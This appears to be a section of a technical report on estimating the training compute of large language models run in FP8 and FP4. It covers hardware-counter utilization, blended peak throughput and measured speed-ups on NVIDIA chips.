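The two errors are equal in size when the speed-up s is the square root of 2, about 1.41. The BF16 peak gives the better estimate at smaller speed-ups, and the FP8 peak at larger ones. For FP4, the 2 becomes the ratio of the FP4 peak to the BF16 peak. On a B300 that ratio is 6, so the errors are 6/s and 1/s, and the two estimates are equally far off when s is about 2.4.

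An estimator who has some evidence about s can avoid both errors by multiplying the borrowed utilization by s/2, which converts it to a share of the FP8 peak. For example, 40% becomes 28% when s is 1.4. A later section collects measurements of s.

A utilization measured in BF16 is usually too high to use with the FP8 peak speed. Schultheis and Alistarh trained the same models on the same hardware in both formats, and utilization was lower in FP8 in all 25 comparisons. On one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 71% utilization in BF16 and 61% in FP8, although it processed 59% more tokens per second in FP8. Utilization drops because FP8 speeds up the matrix multiplications but not the rest of the work, and converting numbers to FP8 takes extra time.

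The 61% utilization figure is a share of a peak adjusted for the operations that stayed in BF16. As a share of the plain FP8 peak, it would be about 56%, so using the BF16 figure of 71% with that peak would overstate the compute by about a quarter. Gaming GPUs are a poor guide to the exact size of this effect in a large cluster, where communication between chips takes more of the time.

A better source for the utilization figure is a run in the same number format, on a similar model, with a known peak speed as the divisor. Behemoth's utilization of 20% of the FP8 peak is one such figure for a large mixture-of-experts model, if Meta did use H100s. Few others are available so far, which is why the correction by s is useful.

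### Utilization from hardware counters

Utilization can also come from the chip itself. NVIDIA GPUs keep a count of the clock cycles in which their tensor cores are working. Pedersen and colleagues combine this with the clock speed:

utilization = share of cycles with tensor cores busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The clock speed matters because a GPU lowers it to limit power use and temperature. While one H100 continuously multiplied large BF16 matrices, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz. The published peak is based on 1,830 MHz, so this chip would have reached only 74% of its peak speed even if its tensor cores had been busy in every cycle.

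Calculating utilization from hardware counters requires no information about the model or the number format. A tensor core does twice as many operations per busy cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but the FP8 peak is also twice as high, so the result is always a share of the peak for the format in use. If the counters on an H100 show 25% during an FP8 run, the chip achieved about 495 TFLOP/s, and multiplying the 25% by the BF16 peak would give half of that. An estimator who uses counters must therefore know the format, while one who uses a reported utilization needs to know only which peak speed was used to calculate it.

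To test accuracy, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and format. They compared the counter-based figure with the true utilization, calculated from the matrix sizes and the time taken, and then corrected for the extra operations that padding adds. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

| Chip | Format | Error from counters alone | Error after padding correction |
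|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The counters are about as accurate in FP8 and NVFP4 as in FP16. Before correction, they are least accurate in TF32, because NVIDIA's software uses different routines for it that need more padding.

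The two measures of utilization agree less closely in real training than in isolated multiplications. Across the 608 jobs on H100s, the hardware counters and the training software both gave an average utilization of about 25%, but their figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of the disagreement arose because the software miscounted the FLOP in 82 jobs. Excluding those jobs raised the correlation between the two measures from 0.53 to 0.78. The measures agreed better in large jobs, with differences below 5 percentage points in those that used at least 768 GPUs.

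The 6,144-GPU run tested more directly whether the format matters, because it switched between mixed formats and BF16. After a switch to BF16, the counters and the reported utilization both rose, since tensor cores need more cycles to do the same operations in BF16. The two measures agreed to within 1 percentage point on average in both modes.

Counters also include operations that a chip repeats to save memory. In a job on 256 GB200 GPUs, the training software reported 26% utilization while the counters showed 34%. The chips were calculating the forward pass twice, and the software's figure rose to 33% once Pedersen and colleagues included the repeated work. In such a case, an estimate based on counters would be roughly a third higher than the count from the model, so the estimator should subtract the repeated operations before comparing the two.

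Outsiders rarely see these counters, but data centre operators can read them without changing the customer's training code. A regulator could then combine measured utilization with the chip-hours that Erben and colleagues suggest checking with cloud providers. The developer would still have to disclose the number format, because a 25% reading means twice as many FLOP in FP8 as in BF16.

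## Runs that mix number formats

A developer who reports training "in FP8" has usually run most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 and other operations in BF16 or FP32. To choose the right peak speed, an estimator has to know how much of the arithmetic used BF16 or FP32 and which of those operations affect the peak.

### Where DeepSeek-V3 uses FP8

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on H800 GPUs and described the number format of each operation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

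Most of the model's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters. Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications with equal amounts of arithmetic, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. A developer who ran one of them in BF16 would do only two thirds of the linear layers' arithmetic in FP8.

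| Part of the training run | Format | Share of the matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, all three multiplications | FP8 | Most of it |
| Attention operators, which relate tokens to one another | BF16 or FP32 | Small for short texts, larger for long ones |
| Output head, which scores every possible next token | BF16 or FP32 | Small |
| Gating, which picks the experts for each token | BF16 or FP32 | Very small |
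| Embedding, which looks up a list of numbers for each token | BF16 or FP32 | Almost none |
| Normalization, which rescales values between layers | BF16 or FP32 | None |
| Main copy of the parameters, and their gradients | FP32 | None (storage and updates) |
| Running averages kept by the optimizer, the program that updates the parameters | BF16 | None (storage and updates) |

DeepSeek kept the longer formats for operations sensitive to rounding, and for some that need so little compute that a longer format adds little to the total. It first tried the scheme on two smaller models, training each on about 1 trillion tokens. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from training in BF16.

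DeepSeek also stored some intermediate values in a custom 12-bit format. It sent values to the experts in FP8 and collected the results in BF16. These choices save memory and network time, which can raise utilization, but they don't change the hardware's peak throughput.

Other developers keep different operations in higher precision. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs*, a recipe for training mixture-of-experts models on GB200s, keeps the output head in a higher-precision format because low precision there harms training. It also leaves two of the linear layers that feed attention unconverted, because they are so small that converting their inputs to 8 bits would cancel the gain. Despite its title, *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) keeps three of the matrix products inside attention in BF16. An estimator who needs the exact share of low-precision arithmetic therefore has to look for a breakdown by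 operation rather than rely on the recipe's name.

### How Hopper chips add up FP8 products

Even inside an FP8 multiplication, some of the arithmetic happens in a longer format. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of K products, where K is the length of the rows and columns that the chip multiplies together. An FP8 number has too few digits to hold such a sum accurately, so the chip does the adding, or accumulation, in a longer format. Software has commonly relied on FP32, which keeps 23 bits after the binary point. The FP8 units in NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, keep only 13. They work as follows:

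1. The tensor core multiplies 32 pairs of FP8 numbers.
2. It shifts the products to line up with the largest of them, much as a person lines up decimal points before adding a column of figures.
3. It cuts off whatever lies beyond the 13th bit after the binary point.
4. It adds what remains to the running sum, which it also stores with 13 bits after the point.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the precision of these sums as about 14 bits. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) give 13 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper from the same company. The figures agree if the 14 bits include the leading 1, which the format doesn't store. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's manual gives only a range, between the precision of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

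Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, independently measured how many bits the H100 keeps after the binary point when adding. Their test adds two equal, tiny numbers to 1 and enlarges them until the chip's answer changes. The H100's answer changed once the numbers reached 2⁻¹³, or about 0.0001, which means it keeps 13 bits.

More precision is lost as the running sum grows. When the sum is 1, the chip drops any product smaller than about 0.0001. When it reaches 64, the chip drops any product smaller than about 0.008. Long sums, which are common in large models, therefore lose the most precision. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, with each entry of the result a sum of 4,096 products, and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2%.

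DeepSeek's remedy was to keep the sums inside the tensor cores short. Colfax Research's *DeepSeek-R1 and FP8 Mixed-Precision Training* explains that the tensor cores run four instructions of 32 products each. The software then passes the partial sum of 128 products to the CUDA cores, the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which add it to a running total in FP32. For K = 4096, this happens 32 times for each number in the result. DeepSeek found that 128 products was the shortest interval that clearly improved accuracy without slowing the chip much.

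The CUDA cores also multiply each partial sum by a scale factor before adding it. DeepSeek rescales numbers in small groups to fit the narrow range of FP8, using groups of 128 for the values that flow through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. The scale factor therefore changes every 128 products, and Hopper's tensor cores can't apply it themselves.

This kind of accumulation is common in FP8 training on Hopper chips. Colfax Research notes that CUTLASS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, uses it by default in its FP8 code for Hopper. On the newer B200, Khattak and Mikaitis found 25 bits after the binary point for FP8, more than FP32 stores, so the chip no longer needs the workaround for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues note that this generation can also apply scale factors to small groups of values inside the tensor cores.

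### Why the FP32 peak is the wrong one

A compute estimate would be far too low if a reader saw "FP32 accumulation" in a technical report and used the chip's FP32 peak. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) gives the H100's BF16 peak as 989.4 TFLOP/s on tensor cores and 133.8 on CUDA cores. The FP8 peak is about 15 times the CUDA-core BF16 peak, and CUDA cores are slower still in FP32.

The FP32 work is also about 0.8% of the arithmetic. For every 128 products, the tensor cores do 128 multiplications and 128 additions, or 256 FLOP. The CUDA cores then do about 2 more, one to apply the scale factor and one to add the result to the full sum. The operation count doesn't include these 2, because a model trained in BF16 would not need them.

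Tensor cores also add up BF16 products in a longer format, but nobody uses the FP32 peak for a BF16 run, because a published peak speed refers to the format of the numbers the chip multiplies.

Although the extra operations are few, they run on much slower units. Two operations at the CUDA cores' BF16 speed take about 12% as long as 256 FP8 operations on the tensor cores, and they take longer in FP32. DeepSeek hid most of this time by having one group of threads add up partial sums while another keeps the tensor cores busy. Zhao and colleagues say that constantly moving partial sums between the two kinds of core still reduces efficiency. Any time lost this way lowers the utilization U in the hardware formula, but the peak H is still the FP8 peak.

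Khattak and Mikaitis did find one case in which the 16-bit peak is the right one for FP8 inputs. NVIDIA chips have more than one instruction for multiplying matrices, and when a program on an H100 or B200 uses an older one on FP8 numbers, the chip converts them to FP16 and multiplies them in its 16-bit units. DeepSeek used the newer instruction, which runs in true FP8. The problem is most likely to occur in custom software, and one sign of it would be an FP8 run that is no faster than a BF16 run.

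### Deriving the blended peak

Unlike accumulation, the attention operators and the output head are matrix multiplications in their own right and belong in the operation count. When they run in BF16, the chip can't exceed its BF16 peak while computing them, so its highest possible average speed over the whole run lies between the BF16 and FP8 peaks.

Suppose a run needs F operations, of which a share f are in FP8 and the rest in BF16. Let H₈ and H₁₆ be the peaks in the two formats. At full speed, the FP8 part takes f × F ÷ H₈ seconds and the BF16 part takes (1 − f) × F ÷ H₁₆ seconds. Both parts need the same tensor cores, so the times add up. Dividing the F operations by the total time gives the blended peak:

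blended peak = 1 ÷ (f/H₈ + (1 − f)/H₁₆)

Each additional format adds a term of the same kind to the bracket. Pedersen and colleagues used a three-term version, which they called "effective peak", for their 6,144-GPU run in NVFP4, FP8 and BF16.

A plain weighted average, f × H₈ + (1 − f) × H₁₆, gives too high a speed because a BF16 operation occupies the chip for twice as long as an FP8 operation. Similarly, a car that drives half the distance of a trip at 50 km/h and the other half at 100 km/h averages 67 km/h, not 75, because it spends twice as long on the slow half. If half the operations are in each format, the blended peak is 1.33 times the BF16 peak, while the plain average would be 1.5 times.

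The table gives the blended peak as a multiple of the BF16 peak.

| Share of operations in the shorter format | FP8 (peak 2 × BF16) | FP4 on a B200 (4 × BF16) | FP4 on a B300 (6 × BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 3.48 | 4.80 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Leaving a tenth of the operations in BF16 lowers the ceiling by 9% for FP8, but by a third for FP4 on a B300. The error from using a plain average also grows with the speed gap between the formats. The average is at most 12.5% too high for FP8, but it can be about twice the true ceiling for FP4 on a B300.

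### A worked example from LLMQ

LLMQ, the training software by Schultheis and Alistarh, divides the work much as DeepSeek does. The linear layers inside the model run in FP8, while attention and the output head stay in BF16. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they break down the operations needed for each token:

| Operation | Format | Billion FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | FP8 | 39.2 |
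| Output head | BF16 | 3.3 |
| Attention | BF16 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 43.1 |

The FP8 share f is 39.2 ÷ 43.1, or about 0.91. One of their GPUs, the RTX 4090, has a BF16 peak of 165.2 TFLOP/s. If its FP8 peak is twice that, the least time each part can take is:

- FP8: 39.2 × 10⁹ ÷ (330.4 × 10¹²) = 119 microseconds
- BF16: 3.9 × 10⁹ ÷ (165.2 × 10¹²) = 24 microseconds

The total is about 142 microseconds per token. Doing everything in BF16 would take at least 261 microseconds, so the mixed run could be at most 1.83 times as fast. The blended peak is 1.83 × 165.2, or about 303 TFLOP/s. The BF16 operations are 9% of the arithmetic but take 17% of the time.

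Schultheis and Alistarh put the highest possible speed-up at 90%, rather than 83%. A plain weighted average of the speeds gives 91%, so they probably used that method for this figure. But they calculated their utilization figures by adding the times. At a minimum of 142 microseconds per token, the GPU could process about 7,030 tokens per second. It processed 4,300, which is 61% of that and matches the utilization they report.

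At 4,300 tokens per second and 43.1 billion FLOP per token, the GPU achieved about 185 TFLOP/s. This is a utilization of 61% against the blended peak, 56% against the FP8 peak and 112% against the BF16 peak. A GPU can't exceed the peak of the format it is using, so the 112% figure means that at least part of the run used a faster format than BF16.

### How much of the ceiling LLMQ reached

Schultheis and Alistarh report that FP8 is in practice about 50% faster for larger models, well below the ceiling. The table shows the speedup in each of their tests.

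| Parameters | One RTX 5060 Ti | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S | One DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27% | 20% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 8% |
| 3 billion | 55% | 51% | 46% | 25% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 59% | 51% | 31% | 41% |
| 14 billion | – | 54% | 50% | 41% | – |
| 32 billion | – | – | 54% | 30% | – |

The blended peak explains only part of why FP8 training is less than twice as fast, because it covers only matrix multiplication. Before each FP8 multiplication, the software has to find the largest value in a matrix, rescale the matrix and round it. In the backward pass it also has to rearrange matrices, because these GPUs accept FP8 inputs in only one layout. Small models gain least because operations other than matrix multiplication take up more of their training time, and FP8 doesn't speed those up. The output head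 is probably also a larger share of their arithmetic, since the number of possible tokens doesn't shrink with the rest of the model.

These results may not apply to a large training run, because the RTX cards are gaming GPUs, the L40S is a professional card and the DGX Spark is a small desktop computer. An H100 has six times the BF16 speed of an RTX 4090 but only 3.3 times the memory bandwidth, so steps that depend on memory speed would take up relatively more of its time, leaving less for FP8 to improve. On the other hand, H100s in one server can exchange data 14 times as fast as RTX 4090s. The researchers also picked the fastest memory settings separately for each format, so the speed-ups compare the best FP8 setup with the best BF16 setup.

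The peak figures are another source of error. On a single large matrix multiplication, the L40S reached only about 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s, while the RTX 5060 Ti reached 108% of its supposed peak. A blended peak calculated from specification sheets includes such errors. The L40S's shortfall explains some of its low utilization, which was 27–34% in FP8, compared with 51–61% for four RTX 4090s.

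### Runs that change format partway through

Formats can also change during training. The Kempner Institute's documentation for its KempnerForge training software describes a standard pattern for production runs, in which the run starts in BF16 while the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) is still rising, switches to FP8 for most of training, and may return to BF16 at the end. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a language model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 up to a total of 6 trillion.

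If the developer reports GPU-hours for each phase, the simplest method is to estimate each phase separately, with its own peak and utilization, and add the results. If only the total is available, the estimate can use the blended peak for the whole run, with f as the share of all operations in the shorter format. The NVFP4 phase of *Dory1.0-4B* covered about 76% of the tokens. If every operation in that phase had run in FP4, every token had required the same number of operations, and the chip's FP4 peak were four times its BF16 peak, the blended peak would be about 2.3 times the BF16 peak. The true figure is lower because only the linear layers used FP4.

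A short excerpt from a training log can be misleading because it may cover only the BF16 warm-up. Utilization measured then is a poor guide to the speed of the later FP8 phase, which may account for most of the GPU-hours.

### When the blended peak is worth calculating

The blended peak is most useful for judging how well a developer used its chips. A mixed run looks less efficient than it was when measured against the FP8 peak, because part of its work couldn't run at that speed, and more efficient than it was when measured against the BF16 peak. Using the blended peak removes the effect of the format but leaves the losses from memory, communication and waiting, without separating them. For instance, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 for communication, so matrix multiplication could use at most 85% of the chip in any format.

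An estimator also needs the blended peak when a developer used it to calculate a published utilization. Schultheis and Alistarh calculated theirs this way, as did Pedersen and colleagues. Multiplying LLMQ's 61% utilization by the full FP8 peak instead would overstate the compute by 9%. Tao and colleagues avoid the complication by dividing by the B300's BF16 peak for every run, including those in MXFP8, and they warn that the result isn't utilization of the FP8 peak.

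The blended peak is seldom worth calculating for an estimate of total compute. Finding f requires a breakdown of the model's operations, and anyone who has that and the number of training tokens can count the operations directly. The blended peak is therefore useful only when a model's architecture is published but the amount of training data is not. Even then, with 91% of operations in FP8, the blended peak is only 8% below the FP8 peak, which matters much less than the choice of a utilization between 30% and 50%. For an FP4 run, the correction is large enough to be worth making.

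An estimator who has the achieved speed doesn't need a blended peak. A sample log in PyTorch's documentation for FP8 training shows a speed of 443.78 TFLOP/s per GPU and a utilization of 44.87%. Dividing the speed by the utilization gives 989 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak of an H100, so the software calculated utilization from the BF16 peak even though the run used FP8. The estimator can ignore the percentage and multiply 443.78 TFLOP/s by the GPU time. Applying the 44.87% to a blended peak because the run mixed formats would overstate the compute by up to a factor of two.

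## How much speed low precision gains in practice

Measured values of the realized speed-up s range from about 1.07 to 2.01, with mixture-of-experts models at the low end. Based on peak speeds, s would be 2 for FP8 and 4 or 6 for FP4.

### Why training gains less than the peak suggests

A shorter format speeds up only part of the work. Let t be the share of BF16 training time that goes to operations the format can speed up, and r the factor by which it speeds them up. Let c be the extra time for converting numbers, as a share of BF16 training time. Then

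s = 1 ÷ (1 − t + t/r + c)

Tao and colleagues profiled a small mixture-of-experts model on B300s. In BF16, matrix multiplications and the transfer of tokens to experts took 65% of the GPU's working time. If MXFP8 had halved all of that without adding any work, the speed-up s would have been 1.48. Converting numbers between formats added work equal to 10% of the BF16 time, which lowers the figure to 1.29. The measured speed-up was 1.21. The formula is only approximate here, because some operations overlap and some of the multiplications and transfers ran less than twice as fast as in BF16.

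Further increases in r bring smaller and smaller gains. With the same 65% and no time spent on conversion, s would be 1.95 if the arithmetic were four times as fast and only 2.18 if it were six times as fast. The B300's higher FP4 peak would therefore add little speed for a model like this one.

Conversion takes up a smaller share of the time in wider layers, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the number of input values to convert. Tao and colleagues timed single layers on a B300, with 32,768 tokens in each multiplication. The table gives the speed in MXFP8 as a multiple of the speed in BF16.

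| Layer width (in → out) | Multiplication alone | Including conversion of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 → 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 → 2,048 | 1.76 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 → 4,096 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| 8,192 → 4,096 | 1.92 | 1.52 |

For the narrowest layer, MXFP8 is four times slower than BF16. This slowdown affects mixture-of-experts models most, because they split each batch of tokens among many experts and so do many small multiplications instead of a few large ones.

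Conversion also adds memory traffic. In a simple implementation, the chip writes a 16-bit result to memory, reads it back to find the scale factor, and writes a lower-precision copy for the next multiplication. Hu reduced this traffic by fusing the steps, so the program that produces a result also converts it. The format affects how well this works. With standard NVFP4, the chip needs the largest value in the whole matrix before it can finish scaling any of it, while with MXFP4, another 4-bit format, it needs only the largest of 32 neighbouring values.

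Communication between chips also limits the gain. MXFP8 values take 48% fewer bytes than BF16 values, so they take less time to transfer, but the links are no faster and the chips still have to wait for one another.

Finally, some layers have to stay in BF16. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. It found that training diverged if every linear layer used FP4, so it kept 16% of them in BF16. If those layers were of average size, the blended peak for the linear layers would be 2.7 times the BF16 peak on a GB200 and 3.3 times on a GB300, instead of 4 and 6 times.

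The paper reports no measured training speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, the earlier work simulated NVFP4 but ran the multiplications in BF16, so BF16 peak throughput is the right figure for estimating the compute of the 12-billion-parameter run.

### An 8-billion-parameter model in FP4

Hu's September 2026 study compares BF16 and FP4 training speeds in the most detail. It uses a model that follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. Hu timed each recipe on GB200s over steps 40 to 100 of a short test, then compared training loss (a measure of prediction error) in separate runs of 160 billion tokens.

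| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | s | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP4 peak | Training loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1.00 | 43.6% | – | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's standard software | 27,622 | 1.47 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 1.34% |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,078 | 1.44 | 62.7% | 15.7% | 0.87% |
| NVFP4, custom software | 32,491 | 1.73 | 75.3% | 18.8% | 2.69% |
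| MXFP4, custom software, with mixing step | 37,247 | 1.98 | 86.3% | 21.6% | 2.11% |
| MXFP4, custom software, without mixing step | 37,877 | 2.01 | 87.7% | 21.9% | 6.53% |

Hu calls the share of BF16 peak "BF16 MFU". Each token takes 57.9 billion FLOP, so 18,812 tokens per second is 1,090 TFLOP/s, or 43.6% of the BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. The standard NVFP4 run reached 1,600 TFLOP/s, or 64.0% of the same peak, so the rise from 43.6% to 64.0% is the gain in speed. On B300s, Hu's fastest recipe reached 101% of the BF16 peak.

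The fastest recipe also had by far the largest loss penalty. Adding a Hadamard transform, which mixes groups of 32 numbers so that one very large value doesn't spoil the scale for the rest, cut the penalty from 6.53% to 2.11% and reduced speed by less than 2%. Few developers would reject that tradeoff, so 1.98 is a more realistic upper value for this test than 2.01. The penalties are uncertain because Hu trained each recipe only once. On a separate set of text, the MXFP4 model with the Hadamard transform had a slightly lower loss than the BF16 model.

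The recipes also differ in more than number format. To save memory, the BF16 run repeated the forward pass for four of the model's 32 blocks, while the FP4 runs repeated it for one. The BF16 run therefore did roughly 3% more arithmetic, so the format and its software account for a speed-up of about 1.43 rather than 1.47 in the standard NVFP4 run. The custom recipes also process twice as many sequences at a time and use Hu's fused programs. The custom NVFP4 recipe is 18% faster than the one that uses NVIDIA's standard software with the same kind of scaling.

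### The error from using the FP4 peak

At the measured speed, the standard NVFP4 recipe would need about 1,610 GPU-hours to train the model on 160 billion tokens. At 57.9 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, that training would take 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Suppose an outsider knows a training run's GPU-hours and number format, and assumes the 40% utilization typical of BF16 runs. With the GB200's FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s, the outsider would estimate 4,000 TFLOP/s for a GPU that achieved 1,600.

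| Calculation | Assumed TFLOP/s per GPU | Training compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the FP4 peak | 4,000 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.5 times too high |
| 40% of the BF16 peak | 1,000 | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 1.6 times too low |
| 40% of the BF16 peak, multiplied by s = 1.47 | 1,470 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 8% too low |

The last row is still slightly low because the model's true utilization in BF16 was 43.6% rather than 40%. With the fastest MXFP4 recipe, the first calculation would be 1.8 times too high and the second 2.2 times too low.

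### FP8 on mixture-of-experts models

Tao and colleagues measured the 21% gain by training the same model in both formats on four B300s, with the same starting weights, data and token routing. The model had 13 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, and they repeated each measurement three times. Nearly all the gain came from the feed-forward layers (the experts and similar layers that every token uses) and from sending tokens to experts in fewer bytes, while converting the attention layers added little.

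Their software still runs one of the three multiplications for each expert in BF16, because their 8-bit version of it was slower. That alone limits the speed-up of the experts' arithmetic to a factor of 1.5. The four GPUs fit in one server, so the test also leaves out the slower network between servers.

PyTorch tested a much larger model with the cloud company Nebius. They trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s and reported a gain of 41%, but most of it came from communication software:

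| Set-up | Tokens per second | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 651 | – |
| BF16 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library | 859 | 32% |
| MXFP8 for the experts, with DeepEP | 918 | 7% |

The s for this test is therefore 1.07, not 1.41. It is low partly because the software couldn't yet use MXFP8 for the attention layers and the experts that every token uses. The chips also spent little time on arithmetic, so faster multiplication couldn't help much. If the speeds are per GPU, which is the only plausible reading, 859 tokens per second corresponds to about 8% of the BF16 peak.

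NVIDIA's *Performance*, a set of benchmark tables for the company's training software, reports faster runs of the same model. In the November 2025 release, 256 GB300s processed 3,848 tokens per second per GPU in BF16 and 4,357 in MXFP8, a speed-up of 1.13, with the model divided among the chips in the same way for both formats. On GB200s the speed-up was 1.28, from 3,139 to 4,018, but NVIDIA divided the model differently in the two formats. The GB300 figure therefore better isolates the effect of the format, though the GB200 figure may be closer to what developers would get, since they can choose the best layout for each format.

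Software updates can affect speed more than the number format does. Between the February and August 2026 software releases, NVIDIA raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 in MXFP8 on GB300s by 36%, from 4,612 to 6,288 tokens per second. An estimator who uses a utilization figure from an older run could therefore err more because the software is outdated than because of the choice between BF16 and FP8.

Developers can also use the gain to train a larger model. Tao and colleagues' 1.2-trillion-parameter model ran at 858 TFLOP/s per GPU in MXFP8, almost the same speed as a 70-billion-parameter model in BF16 (853 TFLOP/s). The larger model needed so much memory that the chips had to repeat the forward pass for every layer, which reduced throughput by about a fifth in a separate test. An estimator who applied the smaller model's utilization to the BF16 peak would get the larger model's speed almost exactly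 right, but using the FP8 peak would double the estimate.

### Large dense models

Dense models have larger multiplications and don't send tokens between experts, so they should gain more. The June 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists these speeds for Llama 3.1 405B:

| Chip | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of peak in the format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP8 | 822 | 83% | 42% |
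| GB200 | FP8 | 2,129 | 85% | 43% |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 2,944 | 118% | 29% |
| GB300 | FP8 | 2,646 | 106% | 53% |
| GB300 | NVFP4 | 3,575 | 143% | 24% |

The GB300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, but NVFP4 was only 1.35 times as fast with the same layout. For the smaller Llama 3 70B, the April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* shows NVFP4 running 1.56 times as fast as MXFP8 on GB300s and 1.28 times on GB200s.

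NVIDIA gives no BF16 speed for these dense models, so s has to be inferred. Large BF16 runs usually reach 30–50% of the peak, and a well-tuned benchmark might reach 50–60%. At 50–60%, s would be 1.4–1.7 for FP8 on the H100, 2.0–2.4 for NVFP4 on the GB200 and 2.4–2.9 for NVFP4 on the GB300.

An estimator can also skip s and use the utilization measured in an FP8 run, provided that run trained the same type of model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, or 19% of the FP8 peak. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, reached 42% on the same number of H100s. Using Llama's figure for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.2, even with the right peak.

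### FP4 on mixture-of-experts models

Moving to FP4 gained almost no speed in NVIDIA's tests of Nemotron 3 Super, one of its own mixture-of-experts models. In NVIDIA's August 2026 tables, NVFP4 was 4% faster than MXFP8 on GB300s and 2% faster on GB200s. In an earlier NVIDIA test on B200s, NVFP4 was 11% slower, although with a different layout. If NVFP4 adds 2–4% to the MXFP8 speed-ups for DeepSeek-V3, s relative to BF16 is roughly 1.15–1.35. This estimate combines results from two models, so it is only a rough guide.

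AMD has published a recipe for training a mixture-of-experts model in 4 bits, but it gives no value for s. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B on AMD's MI300X chips. They simulated MXFP4 in software because the chips can't multiply MXFP4 numbers directly. The MXFP4 run needed 5% more training steps than BF16 to reach the same loss, or 20% more without a method that stops parameters from flipping between neighbouring 4-bit values.

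A hardware-based estimate includes the real operations performed in extra training steps, because those steps lengthen the run. They also reduce the developer's gain from low precision. If FP4 makes each step 1.2 times as fast but training takes 5% more steps, the whole run is 1.14 times as fast.

### Which speed-up to use

The table collects the speed-ups relative to BF16. The inferred rows depend on the assumptions above and deserve less weight than the measured ones.

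| Format | Chip | Type of model | s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | H100 | Dense, 405 billion parameters | 1.4–1.7 | Inferred from NVIDIA |
| MXFP8 | B300 | Mixture of experts, 13 billion | 1.21 | Measured by Tao and colleagues |
| MXFP8, some experts only | B200 | Mixture of experts, 671 billion | 1.07 | Measured by PyTorch |
| MXFP8 | GB200 | Mixture of experts, 671 billion | 1.28 | Measured by NVIDIA, layouts differ |
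| MXFP8 | GB300 | Mixture of experts, 671 billion | 1.13 | Measured by NVIDIA |
| NVFP4 | GB200 | Dense, 8 billion | 1.44–1.73 | Measured by Hu |
| MXFP4 | GB200 | Dense, 8 billion | 1.98–2.01 | Measured by Hu |
| NVFP4 | GB200 | Dense, 405 billion | 2.0–2.4 | Inferred from NVIDIA |
| NVFP4 | GB300 | Dense, 405 billion | 2.4–2.9 | Inferred from NVIDIA |
| NVFP4 | GB200 and GB300 | Mixture of experts | 1.15–1.35 | Inferred from NVIDIA |

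For a large mixture-of-experts model trained in FP8, a speedup s of about 1.2 is reasonable, since all four measured values are within about 12% of it. All four are also below 1.41, the value above which the FP8 peak becomes the better choice for a borrowed BF16 utilization. An estimator who makes no correction should therefore use the BF16 peak for these models.

The main weakness is that all four measurements come from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, while DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on the older Hopper generation. Hopper chips multiply more slowly, so multiplication may take a larger share of the time, and FP8 may therefore speed up training more. But Hopper chips also need extra work to add up FP8 products accurately, so s could be higher or lower than on Blackwell.

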